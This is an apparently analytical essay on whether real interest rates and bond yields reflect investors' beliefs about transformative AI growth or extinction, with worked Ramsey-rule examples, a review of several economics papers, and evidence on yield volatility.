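AI could also shift income towards people who save most of what they earn. This is the main idea of Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*. The owners of capital in his model enjoy being wealthy for its own sake as well as for what they can buy. The real rate is

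r = ρ − θc + growth of c

where c is the owners' consumption and θ measures how much they like wealth. This is the Ramsey rule with γ = 1 and an extra term, −θc, which lowers the rate as the owners get richer. Once consumption has stopped growing, the formula becomes

r = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth. To take illustrative numbers, if ρ is 4 percent and θW is 1, the rate is 2 percent. If wealth then triples, the rate falls to 1 percent.

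AI capital does work that people used to do, so its owners receive a larger share of income as they install more of it. They save much of the extra income, which makes a large stock of capital cheaper to maintain. As a result, the economy can settle with either a little AI capital or a lot of it, and the interest rate is lower when there is a lot.

The economy gets from the first to the second only if investors overestimate the returns on AI capital for a while, because investors who start with little of it and value it correctly will not build enough. During the overestimate, share prices rise, firms invest heavily, owners consume less to pay for the investment, and interest rates rise. Share prices fall when the evidence disappoints investors, but if firms have already installed enough capital, it stays in use and the interest rate ends up lower than it began. If the disappointment comes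 too early, the economy returns to where it started.

Andrews and Farboodi mention that Caballero's work could explain a fall in yields on good news about AI. An earlier abstract of his working paper focused on saving by rich owners. In the July 2026 version, rates fall only in the long run, because demand for investment pushes them up first. A ten-year yield could cover both phases, so it might rise or fall, and Caballero does not estimate the effect in basis points. The economy in his model also moves from one stable level of output to another, so the model is a better guide to a large investment boom than to permanent growth of 30 percent.

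### When rich people still want the money

Chow and colleagues discuss two reasons why marginal utility might stay high in a boom, so that the real rate would not rise.

The arrival of new goods could change how much the same chance of transformative AI moves interest rates. The economist Philip Trammell showed that new goods can keep marginal utility high forever, even as consumption grows without limit. A woman with sixteen times her present income might not want more of what she buys now, but she might badly want a treatment that adds twenty healthy years of life. Nicholas Decker, quoted on Marginal Revolution, makes a similar argument about goods that get better without getting more expensive. If a dollar will buy a much better television in the future, people have a reason to save more today, and interest rates could fall.

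The improvement has to be very large to cancel the effect of 30 percent growth. If the boom starts at once and makes people 16 times as rich by 2036, new goods would have to make an extra unit of consumption 16 times as valuable, at any given level of consumption, for the bond's price to stay the same with γ = 1. With γ = 2, they would have to make it about 270 times as valuable. In a boom of 10 percent growth, with γ = 1, they would only have to make it a little more than twice as valuable, which is easier to imagine.

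Decker's version also depends on how statisticians measure prices. If a television improves while its price stays the same, and they count this as a price cut, measured inflation falls. The payment on an inflation-linked bond falls with it, so the bondholder gets no benefit from the improvement. Decker's argument works best for goods that price indexes miss or pick up late.

The other possibility is that people care about their position relative to others. Chow and colleagues consider an extreme case in which people care only about the difference between their own consumption and the average. If AI makes everyone richer by the same amount, nobody's marginal utility changes, so nobody has a reason to save less and the real rate doesn't move. They reply that a boom still raises rates if people care even partly about their own consumption. (It also does so if people compare their consumption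 with their own past.)

The result in the extreme case also does not hold if people care only about the ratio of their consumption to the average. An extra unit of consumption then matters less in a richer world, because it is a smaller fraction of the average. With the usual utility function, marginal utility falls exactly as it would if γ were 1, whatever its actual value. A ten percent chance of 30 percent growth would therefore still raise the ten-year yield by 70 basis points.

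Neither new goods nor envy changes the effect of a ten percent chance of extinction, which is still 105 basis points.

### Safer government debt

The models so far assume that the government always pays what it promised. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that investors are less sure that it will, and that faster growth would reassure them. When growth is faster, the government keeps most of the extra tax revenue, because much of its spending does not rise with income. They use rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending, such as Social Security, by only $43 billion.

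Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt, or about 4 percent of its market value of $32.1 trillion. This allows for the usual tendency of faster growth to raise real rates; without that effect, the gain would be $2.5 trillion. They estimate that Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced in the $1.3 trillion, although they give a figure of 101 elsewhere in the same post.

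These are nominal yields. Of the 101-basis-point fall, 39 points come from lower expected inflation, which would not affect the yield on an inflation-linked bond. Another 44 come from a lower term premium, the extra yield investors ask for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones, and 17 from the value investors place on the safety and convenience of Treasuries. The real yield might therefore fall by up to about 60 basis points. If investors gave a ten percent chance to 30 percent growth and expected 0.1 points of extra growth in every other future, the ten-year real yield could then stay almost unchanged.

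Such a large effect from a small change in growth deserves some suspicion. Kung and colleagues themselves point out that Congress might return the extra revenue through tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for the effect in the price of insurance against an American default. The calculation also assumes that markets have not already priced in any of the improvement.

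The fiscal argument is much weaker for transformative growth than for ordinary growth. Even if a boom turned certain default into full repayment, bondholders would already be rich and have little need for the money. With γ = 1 and a ten percent chance of a boom that starts at once, this would lower the ten-year yield by only about 7 basis points. Lower default risk can therefore hide investors' belief in transformative AI only if they also expect AI to improve public finances in futures where it is not transformative.

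### When bondholders might end up poorer

The standard model's largest omission may be the people who lose from transformative AI. Possible losses affect bond prices so strongly that even a small chance of a large loss can outweigh a large chance of becoming rich.

Uncertainty alone lowers rates somewhat, through precautionary saving. Suppose investors think AI is equally likely to leave them a fifth richer or a fifth poorer in 2036 than they would be without it. Their expected consumption is unchanged. But with γ = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/1.2² = 0.69 times as much if they are richer and 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as much if they are poorer. The average is 1.13, so the bond's price rises by 13 percent and the ten-year yield falls by 121 basis points.

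The variance term in the bell-curve formula, −½γ² × variance, describes this effect. The same spread of outcomes lowers the rate more when γ is higher, because a higher γ makes marginal utility rise more steeply as people get poorer. Chow and colleagues accept that news which improves some futures and worsens others can lower the real rate even if it raises expected growth. For example, suppose investors expect AI to add one percentage point a year to growth until 2036. With γ = 2, that alone would raise the real rate by 200 basis points. The variance term cancels this increase if consumption in 2036 has a standard deviation of about 32 percent. That implies a one in six chance of being at least 19 percent poorer than without AI. Those risks are large for a technology most investors would call good news, but a person who expects to lose her profession might find them realistic.

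A ten percent chance of transformative AI can be broken down in the same way. Suppose that 7.5 of the ten points are extinction or unlimited abundance, in which the payment is worth nothing. In the other 2.5 points, AI leaves the bondholder with half the consumption she would have had without it. With γ = 2, halving her consumption multiplies her marginal utility by four, since (1/2)⁻² = 4. The price is

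P/P₀ = 0.9 + 0.075 × 0 + 0.025 × 4 = 1

so the yield does not move at all. If she is poorer in 5 of the ten points instead of 2.5, the price rises by 10 percent and the ten-year yield falls by 95 basis points.

| Bondholder's loss of consumption in the bad futures | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 56% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 75% | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |

*Share of the futures with transformative AI that must be bad for the yield to stay the same, if the payment is worthless in all the others.*

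Risk aversion matters much more here than in the standard model. If the bad futures halve the bondholder's consumption, the share of AI futures that must be bad for rates to fall can be half or only 3 percent, depending on risk aversion.

Bad futures include catastrophes that people survive, which Andrews and Farboodi distinguish from extinction. If AI contributed to a war that destroyed half the economy, the survivors would value a safe payment more than they do now, so fear of such a war would lower real rates. This assumes that the government would still pay its debts in full. If it paid only half of what it owed, each bad future would count half as much, and in the example with γ = 2 the probability of bad futures would have to be 5 percent, rather than 2.5 percent, to keep the yield unchanged.

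### Gains that go to other people

A bondholder can also become poorer during a boom. Maresca reaches almost the opposite conclusion from his earlier one in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI that can automate most human labour raises growth from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, rises from 6 to over 20 percent. Bond yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if Maresca assumes that firms adopt AI very quickly.

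The two models differ in what people can buy. In both, workers fear that their wages will go to the owners of machines. In the 2025 model, they can all protect themselves by buying capital, so they will lend only at a high rate. In the 2026 model, according to Blockworks, a financial news outlet, people who depend on wages have no access to risky investments. They save more, and because they can buy only safe assets, they drive up bond prices, which lowers interest rates.

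Chow and colleagues also consider models with unequal households. In their benchmark case, the real rate is lower because the person who most wants to save faces risks of her own, such as losing her job, but an extra point of growth still raises the rate by the usual amount. This result requires her personal risk to be unrelated to the performance of the whole economy. Maresca's second model violates this condition because the same event makes the economy boom and destroys the saver's wages.

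Investors who own plenty of shares might also be exposed. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes investors who fear that AI will displace their consumption and who cannot buy the private companies that would profit. They pay high prices for the AI shares they can buy, as insurance. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the same fear could raise bond prices. Chen's model illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence that it matters, partly because an AI system generated the whole paper except the preface.

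In reply to the objection about inequality, Chow and colleagues argue that wealthy people have more influence on asset prices because they own most of the assets, and that growth of 30 percent a year would be large enough for the benefits to spread.

Suppose there is a ten percent chance that, by 2036, AI quadruples the consumption of people who own capital and cuts that of workers by a third. With γ = 2, an owner would pay 9 percent less for a ten-year bond and a worker would pay 12.5 percent more. If the market price were a weighted average of the two, the yield would rise only if owners had more than 57 percent of the weight. If they had 90 percent, it would rise by 75 basis points. The first reply is therefore fairly strong if wealth determines the weights.

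The reply is weaker if owners can't easily borrow from workers. With unlimited borrowing, owners would sell bonds to workers until the price came down. If owners can't do this, the workers, who will pay the most, set the price, and the yield falls by 118 basis points. The reply also assumes that people who are wealthy now expect to remain so. According to the table above, if a wealthy investor with γ = 2 expects to lose three quarters of her consumption in 6 percent of the AI futures, that is enough to leave the yield unchanged, even if the payment is worthless to her in the other 94 percent.

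The second reply is right that ten years of 30 percent growth would make it hard to keep anyone poor. Suppose workers account for half of all consumption. Their share would have to fall from 50 to 3 percent to leave them no better off after such a boom than they would have been without AI, and to 1.5 percent to halve their consumption. But after only one year of the boom, a fall from 50 to 38 percent would wipe out their gains, and some booms will be only a year old when a bond matures in 2036. Slower growth also makes losses more likely. At 11 percent, the rate in Maresca's second model, workers would gain nothing from a ten-year boom if their share fell to 20 percent, which is quite possible if machines do most of the work. The reply is therefore persuasive for a very fast boom that has lasted many years, but much less so for the first years of a boom or for growth of around 10 percent.

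Nobody knows how investors divide their AI futures between good and bad ones, and yields alone cannot separate that division from the overall probability. Let p be the chance of transformative AI, q the share of AI futures in which the bondholder is poorer, and k the factor by which her marginal utility rises in them. If the payment is worthless in the rest,

P/P₀ = 1 − p + pqk

and the price stays the same whenever qk = 1, whatever the value of p. With γ = 2 and consumption halved, this happens when a quarter of the AI futures are bad. The yield then does not move whether investors put the chance of transformative AI at 5 percent, 15 percent or 50 percent. It would be a coincidence for the effects to cancel exactly, but they don't have to. If anywhere between 15 and 35 percent of the AI futures are bad, a ten percent chance moves the ten-year yield by no more than 41 basis points in either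 direction. A flat real rate therefore need not mean that investors consider transformative AI unlikely.

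## Whether real rates reflect beliefs about distant growth and extinction

All these models assume that people who expect the economy to change in the 2030s act on that expectation today. If they do, real rates should be higher when people expect faster growth, and people who expect to die early should save less. There is some evidence on both points, though none of it involves anything as strange as transformative AI. Bond prices also have to reflect the beliefs of people with enough money and motive to trade on them. That is harder to establish for a ten percent chance of transformative AI than for a near certainty.

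### Bond yields and later growth

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first compared the real yield on inflation-linked government bonds on the last trading day of each year with the country's average GDP growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. Their data start in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States, and only Britain and the United States have data for the two longer horizons. Higher yields tended to precede faster growth. On the line they fitted to the ten-year data, the American yield of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 corresponds to growth of 2.6 percent a year over the next decade, and the British yield of minus 0.2 percent to growth of 0.7 percent. They admit that forecasting growth this way takes the results "far too seriously".

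The charts contain much less information than the same number of independent points would. Growth from 2000 to 2010 and growth from 2001 to 2011 have nine years in common, so neighbouring points are nearly the same observation. If each year-end with a full decade of later growth supplies one point, the ten-year chart has about 80 points but only about ten separate decades. Even those decades aren't fully independent, because the four economies tend to boom and slump together. At 20 years, Britain and the United States each have only one complete, non-overlapping period.

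Populations were also ageing and growing more slowly during these years. If these changes lowered economic growth and interest rates separately, the charts would look much the same even if investors never thought about growth. Chow and colleagues acknowledge all of this and run no formal tests on the charts.

### Survey forecasts

Their academic version has a better test because it uses what people expected instead of what later happened. The survey firm Consensus Economics asks professional forecasters in 89 countries for ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation. Chow and colleagues compared the growth forecasts with ten-year real rates. To measure those rates, they used yields on inflation-linked bonds for 14 countries and, for a much larger group, yields on ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation. In both cases they subtracted an estimate of default risk based on the price of insurance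 against a government default.

| | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.60 (0.08); 0.21 | 0.65 (0.07); 0.27 | 0.19 (0.04); 0.01 | 0.19 (0.04); 0.01 |
| Change since last survey | 0.99 (0.26); 0.06 | 0.50 (0.22); 0.02 | 0.42 (0.12); 0.01 | 0.23 (0.09); 0.01 |
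| Two-year change | 0.41 (0.15); 0.03 | 0.44 (0.15); 0.05 | 0.33 (0.16); 0.01 | 0.28 (0.15); 0.02 |
| Five-year change | 0.40 (0.18); 0.03 | 0.63 (0.14); 0.10 | 0.89 (0.22); 0.04 | 0.82 (0.21); 0.08 |

*Percentage points of real rate for each extra point of expected growth, from the November 2023 version. Standard errors are in brackets, followed by R², the share of the variation in real rates that expected growth accounts for.*

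Every coefficient is positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Chow and colleagues trust the regressions on changes more than those on levels, because their measures of the level of real rates are imprecise. The average coefficient on changes is 0.53.

Under the Ramsey rule, this coefficient is an estimate of γ. A γ of 0.53 is near the bottom of the range economists usually consider. At that value, a ten percent chance of 30 percent growth by the end of 2036 raises the ten-year real rate by about 50 basis points instead of 70. At 0.19, the lowest estimate in the table, the increase is only 23 basis points.

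Overlap is a problem here too. Consensus Economics ran its surveys twice a year before 2014 and has run them quarterly since, so successive five-year changes share most of their period. The inflation-linked regressions have between 183 and 418 observations, and the others have between 890 and 2,036, but far fewer are independent. Chow and colleagues use Newey-West standard errors, which allow for correlation between observations close in time. But real rates in different countries also move together, and if the standard errors don't allow for that, they are too small.

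The low R² matters more for detecting a modest belief about AI. Expected growth explains at most 27 percent of the variation in the level of real rates and at most 10 percent of the variation in their changes. Chow and colleagues conclude that the Ramsey rule is unlikely to fully explain real rates. Even if the average slope is right, an analyst who sees real rates rise can infer very little about how growth expectations changed.

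These regressions also don't show that growth expectations cause real rates to rise. Chow and colleagues planned to test this with patents. An important new patent should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to the bond market, so a rise in real rates after such patents would be good evidence of causation. The introduction to the November 2023 version lists this test as evidence, but the section on it is marked as in progress and has no results.

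### The dispute about expected inflation

Other economists find a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates, among them Hamilton and others (2016), Lunsford and West (2019), and Rogoff and others (2024). Inflation-linked bonds are too recent for long historical studies, so economists who study earlier periods have to take ordinary yields and subtract an estimate of the inflation people expected at the time.

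Chow and colleagues think much of the earlier research goes wrong here. Lunsford and West, for example, use a statistical rule to predict inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, American inflation over the previous year was 3.7 percent and falling quickly. Chow and colleagues say such a rule would have predicted another 3.7 percent, while professional forecasters expected 2.7. A one-year bond yielding 5 percent would have a real yield of 1.3 percent using the rule's prediction and 2.3 percent using the forecasters'. That one-point difference is about as large as the effect of a ten percent chance of extinction. The example is slightly unfair, since such rules usually predict that inflation will move partway back towards its average, but they do leave out anything people know about the future that isn't reflected in past prices.

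The other difficulty is that historical real rates include default risk. Rogoff and his colleagues estimate that real rates have fallen by about 1.6 basis points a year over several centuries. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), suggested that this trend might overwhelm the effect of productivity booms, since real returns seem to have fallen over the centuries despite periods such as the 1920s. Chow and colleagues suspect that rates fell partly because governments became safer borrowers. For instance, historical estimates of real rates jump during the Napoleonic Wars, when lenders had good reason to fear they would not be repaid.

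Miller, Paron and Wachter (2025), in *Sovereign default and the decline in interest rates*, present a model in which lower inflation and default risk can explain the fall in government bond yields over the last half-century, along with the stability of share valuations and the slowdown in investment and growth. If they are right, a historical study that treats ordinary government yields as safe real rates could miss a true link between real rates and growth or find a false one.

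Measurement error doesn't fully explain the weak results. Chow and colleagues blame it for their smaller coefficients on ordinary bonds, but random errors in the measured real rate would only make the estimate less precise. Errors in the rate would shrink the coefficient only if they were related to expected growth. That could happen if, say, better growth prospects made a government safer and the adjustment for default risk missed part of the improvement. Random errors in the growth forecasts would also shrink the coefficient.

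The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Chow and colleagues also find a weak link in their largest sample, where real rates are only 0.19 percentage points higher for each additional percentage point of expected growth, and expected growth accounts for 1 percent of the variation in rates. Their cleaner data from inflation-linked bonds show a stronger link but cover only about three decades, so they are not decisive against studies with much longer records.

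### From 5 percent growth to 30

Expected growth in these data mostly lies between 0 and 5 percent. Using the results to judge a small chance of 30 percent growth has two separate problems.

Nobody knows whether the slope stays the same at such extreme growth rates. Chow and colleagues concede in the essay that a straight line may not be reasonable for so large a change. Their data also exclude the biggest surprises, because they drop observations in which the ten-year growth forecast changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, to limit noise from crises. They report that the coefficients keep their signs when these observations are included.

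The other problem is that the regressions use a single growth forecast for each country and date. A country where everyone expects 3.4 percent growth therefore looks the same as one where people expect 2 percent without an AI boom but see a ten percent chance of a boom with 30 percent growth. If that chance is spread evenly over the decade, it raises average expected growth to about 3.4 percent. With a slope of 0.53, the regression implies that real rates in both countries should be 75 basis points higher than if everyone expected 2 percent. The standard model with γ = 0.53 gives the same figure for the first country but only 50 basis points for the second, because investors put less weight on futures in which they are rich. And if forecasters report the most likely outcome instead of the average, a ten percent chance of a boom won't appear in their forecasts.

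The regressions are therefore useful evidence that real rates rise with expected growth, and weaker evidence that γ is low. The estimate of how much rates would respond to a ten percent chance of transformative AI still comes from the model.

### Saving when life may be short

There is no comparable test for extinction, because nobody has a reliable record of how the risk has changed over time to compare with interest rates. Chow and colleagues searched the literature for their essay and found essentially no empirical work on the question. They rely instead on studies of whether people save and invest less when they expect to die sooner.

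Two of these studies come from Malawi. Baranov and Kohler (2018) used the gradual arrival of AIDS treatment in different places to estimate the effect of longer life expectancy. They found people saved more and spent more on education. Ciancio and others (2020) told people who were too pessimistic about their survival how long they could expect to live, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock.

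Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that lowers life expectancy to around 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that people in the United States who were pessimistic about their survival saved less, even after controlling for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and social background.

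These results support the idea that people provide less for a future they may not see. But education is a poor measure of saving in general, because a degree, unlike land or money, can't be passed on to children. Someone with Huntington's disease might sensibly skip college and still save for her family. Extinction would remove that reason to save too, so these studies could understate how much the risk of extinction reduces saving by people who care about their heirs.

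The studies also involve much larger changes in the risk of death than a ten percent chance of extinction would. Spread over ten years, that chance adds about one percentage point to each person's annual risk of dying, roughly the ordinary risk for an American aged 60. Responses to Huntington's disease or to AIDS treatment don't show that people would notice so small a change, and if only a few people save less, interest rates hardly move. The only study of a whole population that Chow and colleagues describe in any detail is about education. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) found that when deaths in childbirth fell sharply in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, each additional year of life expectancy raised years of schooling by 3 percent.

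Fear of nuclear war is closer to fear of extinction, because a nuclear war would affect everyone at once. Economists compared American saving during the Cold War with opinion polls about nuclear war and with the "doomsday clock", the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' judgment of how close the world is to catastrophe. They also looked at a 1990 survey of 431 Americans and at saving in 19 rich countries in the 1980s.

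Chow and colleagues report in their essay that people who feared nuclear war saved less, but their academic version reports that such people saved more in the American data and that only the comparison between countries linked fear to lower saving. The essay is probably right about the 1990 survey, since Russett and Slemrod titled their 1993 article on it *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*.

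Either result would be hard to apply to AI. Many people would survive a nuclear war, and someone who expects to survive one but be poor afterward has a reason to save more. The evidence is also only correlational, and many other things affected saving during the Cold War.

Research on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 has the same limitation. Finer (2021) found that a company's shares fell further if its headquarters was in a city more exposed to the missiles. Investors evidently thought about physical destruction, but they were comparing companies that might be destroyed with others that might survive, and they couldn't make that comparison for extinction because no company would survive it.

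### A bet that pays nobody

Suppose people would save less if they believed in a ten percent chance of extinction, but most have never thought about it. Bond prices could still reflect that chance if a few well-informed traders expected to profit by trading on it.

Traders normally profit from knowing something early because everyone else finds out later. If a trader expects an oil shortage, she buys oil, waits for the shortage and sells at a higher price. A trader who bets against bonds because she expects extinction can't wait for the event, since it would kill her before she could use the profit. If nothing happens, she has tied up her money for years and may have lost her job. She can profit only if other investors come to share her fear while there is still time to spend the money. She may doubt that they will, or expect ordinary households to go on saving as before whatever traders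 think.

Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that it holds only if AI kills everyone too suddenly for bond prices to adjust and investors are very slow to recognise the danger. If AI first caused rapid growth or smaller disasters, yields could rise in time for the trader to profit.

This reply works better for a boom than for extinction. Suppose that bond prices do not reflect AI at all and that a trader bets against a ten-year bond at the end of 2026. She sees a ten percent chance of 30 percent annual growth by the end of 2036, with γ = 1. If growth jumps at the end of 2031, investors will demand an annual return about 28 percentage points higher for the remaining five years, and the bond will lose three quarters of its value. The trader collects her profit before the boom has made her rich, so money is still worth as much to her as before. Averaged over all possible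 arrival dates and the 90 percent chance of no boom, her expected profit is 6.7 percent of the bond's price, or about 0.7 percent a year.

If she instead thinks there is a ten percent chance of sudden extinction, and other investors never adopt her view, her expected profit is zero. If they adopt it immediately, she gains 10 percent. If they adopt it at the end of 2031, she gains 5 percent, because half of the dangerous period has passed.

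These are small rewards for the risk. The price of a ten-year bond with a single payment moves by about 10 percent when its yield moves by one percentage point, whatever causes the change. In the growth case, costs of 0.7 percentage points a year would wipe out the expected profit.

The essay makes the bet look more attractive by assuming a larger rise in yields. One of the funds it mentions moves about three times as much as long-term Treasury bonds, in the opposite direction, so it would earn 162 percent if yields rose by three points, the rise that corresponds to Cotra's timelines. For a slightly less than 10 percent chance of transformative AI by the end of 2036, the essay's model gives a rise of only 1.1 points. The same calculation then gives a return of roughly 59 percent. An investor could lose a similar amount if yields fell by 1.1 points first.

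People who expect a boom can also bet on shares instead of interest rates. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow and colleagues' appendix to their essay, noted that Nvidia's share price had risen by about 161 percent in less than a year. The example benefits from hindsight, and shares would be just as useless after extinction. But it suggests that some investors who believe in transformative AI put their money into chipmakers without moving bond prices.

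### Borrowing instead of betting

Chow and colleagues also suggest borrowing now and spending the money, which works even if nobody else changes their mind. But the gain is tiny if the chance of transformative AI is ten percent.

Suppose a woman can afford to spend $50,000 a year for the next forty years. Assume for simplicity that she can borrow and save at a real interest rate of zero, that she is not impatient and that her γ is 1. She learns of a ten percent chance of extinction, spread evenly over the next ten years. Her best plan is to spend about 4 percent more on average during that decade and 1.3 percent less afterwards, which means borrowing about $20,000 against her later income. The change is worth as much to her as an extra $20 a year. If her borrowing rate is even 1.1 percentage points above the government's, she is better off not borrowing.

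Few households can borrow unsecured for ten years on terms close to the government's, so borrowing by people who expect extinction is unlikely to raise interest rates much. A charitable foundation might be able to borrow more cheaply, and it may have a good reason to do so if it thinks AI safety research is much more valuable now than it will be later. That reason would depend mostly on its view of the research, because a ten percent chance of never having to repay a ten-year loan justifies only about one percentage point a year in extra interest.

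Investors who already own bonds can sell them, which is easier. But managers of large holdings can't always act on such a belief. A pension fund has to plan for payments it owes in 2045, and its managers could hardly defend leaving them uncovered because humanity might go extinct first. Banks and insurers hold government bonds partly to satisfy regulators. A manager can sell the bonds in her own retirement account, but that sale is too small to move the price.

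### Traders who have never considered the question

More basically, one commenter on the essay doubted that traders had estimated any probability of transformative AI. Prices combine traders' judgments, and traders are good at forecasting company profits because many of them spend their days studying companies. If they had made no such estimate for transformative AI, low real rates in January 2023 did not show that investors had rejected short timelines.

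Others replied that arguments about AI were widely discussed in public, and that many people at Jane Street, a large trading firm, read LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a frequent topic. Another commenter answered that Jane Street doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates, and that an employee who wanted to make this one would have to leave and persuade someone to give her at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

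A better reply is that it shouldn't matter why a price is wrong. If investors are ignoring an important probability, somebody can make money by paying attention to it. Chow and colleagues give two examples of how quickly investors can act on information. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the responsible contractor before any definitive information was public. After the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, the share price of lithium producers rose by 461 percent, and the economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred from this that the bomb contained lithium.

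The commenters disagreed about whether the pandemic was a similar success. American share prices began to fall sharply on 20 February 2020. Some commenters remembered preparing for the virus weeks earlier and thought investors had been slow. Another pointed out that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries besides China each confirmed ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading abroad.

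In all these cases, a trader could expect to learn within months whether she was right. None of them shows that investors can price an event that is ten years away and will probably not happen. Chow and colleagues list tests of whether markets can forecast far ahead as future work.

Research on bond yields gives some reason to doubt that real rates reflect investors' own beliefs about distant growth and extinction. The economist Sebastian Hillenbrand found that almost all of the fall in long-term yields before the pandemic took place in three-day windows around the Federal Reserve's policy meetings. Christensen and Rudebusch show the same pattern in real yields. Between July 1997 and December 2019, the ten-year TIPS yield fell by an average of 0.67 basis points a day in those windows, or about 3.7 percentage points in total, while its average change on other days was close to zero. Hillenbrand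 attributes the pattern to investors learning about the long-run level of interest rates from the Fed. If he is right, long yields had little to do with transformative AI unless Fed officials were considering it.

The pattern no longer holds. From January 2020 to September 2025, the ten-year TIPS yield still fell around Fed meetings, but on all other days it rose by an average of 0.21 basis points a day, or about 2.7 percentage points in all. Investors now seem to rely less on the Fed for their view of the long run, so their own views about AI, among many other things, could affect yields more.

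Rachel (2025) raises a broader doubt about foresight. He estimates that changes in the supply of and demand for capital have lowered the neutral rate in advanced economies by about 5 percentage points since 1970. His model assumes that people notice and understand these changes only as they arrive, which he considers more plausible than the usual assumption of perfect foresight. The changes include slower population growth and longer retirements, which should be much easier to foresee than transformative AI. The assumption isn't evidence of what investors knew, but if it is roughly right, a ten percent chance of a boom in the 2030s might not affect bond prices until the boom looked close.

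It is no longer plausible that bond investors ignore AI altogether. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields move when companies release new AI models. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to total $7.6 trillion over five years, and according to a Reuters column, this investment is forcing firms that manage money to reconsider AI's long-term effects on the economy, including on the neutral rate. But the column describes an investment boom with higher productivity growth, and a firm can study that scenario carefully without considering how likely 30 percent growth or extinction is.

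### Telling one percent from ten

Even a trader who does ask has little reason to find out whether the chance is one percent or ten. The difference matters for bond prices, since a one percent chance of extinction by the end of 2036 should raise the ten-year yield by 10 basis points and a ten percent chance should raise it by 105. But 2036 will probably end without transformative AI in either case. That outcome has a probability of 99 percent if the chance is one percent and 90 percent if it is ten, so it would favour the lower estimate by only 1.1 to one. It would take about 24 such decades in a row to favour the lower estimate by ten to one.

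An insurance company can tell a one percent risk from a ten percent risk because it sells thousands of similar policies and soon sees how many claims come in. An investment firm can't do this with transformative AI, which will arrive once or not at all, so it can't tell which of its traders had the better estimate and has no sensible way to reward that trader with a bonus.

A trader who sees a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within the next five years expects an answer soon, and she expects yields to rise by many percentage points if other investors come to agree with her. If she is wrong, her employer will also know fairly soon. The argument from market efficiency is therefore much more persuasive against very short timelines than against a ten percent chance by the end of 2036. Investors who ignored the smaller chance would be forgoing some profit, but each could expect to collect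 only a little of it, after years of risk, and perhaps only if other investors changed their minds first.

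## How much real yields move for other reasons

If investors priced in a ten percent chance of extinction by the end of 2036, the ten-year real yield should be about 105 basis points higher. Changes of that size are fairly common. The American ten-year real yield moved by at least 100 basis points in about a fifth of twelve-month periods between January 2003 and December 2024, and nobody attributed most of those moves to AI.

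### The usual size of a change

The Federal Reserve publishes a ten-year real yield for each trading day. The Treasury estimates it from inflation-linked bonds with somewhat more or less than ten years left to run, because a bond rarely has exactly ten. *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025), a table in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database, lists the monthly averages for those 22 years. The standard deviations below measure the typical size of a change in the yield, calculated from every pair of months the given distance apart.

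| Interval | Standard deviation of the change, in basis points |
|---|---|
| One day | about 5 (inferred) |
| One month | 18.5 |
| One year | 75 |
| Five years | 116 |

The daily figure is an estimate from monthly averages, because the table has no daily yields. If each day's change is independent of the last, the change between consecutive 21-trading-day averages has about 14 times the variance of a single day's change. The daily figure is therefore 18.5 divided by the square root of 14, or 4.9 basis points. Averaging also hides some of the movement within months. On the same assumption, the yield typically changes by about 23 basis points from the last day of one month to the last day of the next, compared with 18.5 between monthly averages.

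The five-year figure is the least reliable, since 22 years contain only four separate five-year periods.

Of the 252 twelve-month changes, 49 were at least 100 basis points, 27 of them rises and 22 falls. These large changes cluster, so the chance of one in a given year is not a constant one in five. The years 2008 and 2022 account for 36 percent of the variance of the monthly changes, while no twelve-month change reached 100 basis points between May 2014 and March 2020. A sudden rise of that size would have stood out in 2017, and an analyst might reasonably have looked for an unusual cause, whereas in 2022 it would have been one of several.

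### Panics and policy surprises

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. The ten-year real yield averaged 1.85 percent that month and 2.89 percent in November, a rise of 104 basis points while almost everyone was becoming more pessimistic about growth. By March 2009 it had fallen to 1.71 percent. Tipswatch's *Let's take the long view on real yields* (2025), an article on a site for investors in inflation-linked bonds, attributes the rise to panicked investors selling assets of every kind. An analyst who relied on the Ramsey rule would have wrongly concluded from this rise that investors expected a boom or feared for their lives.

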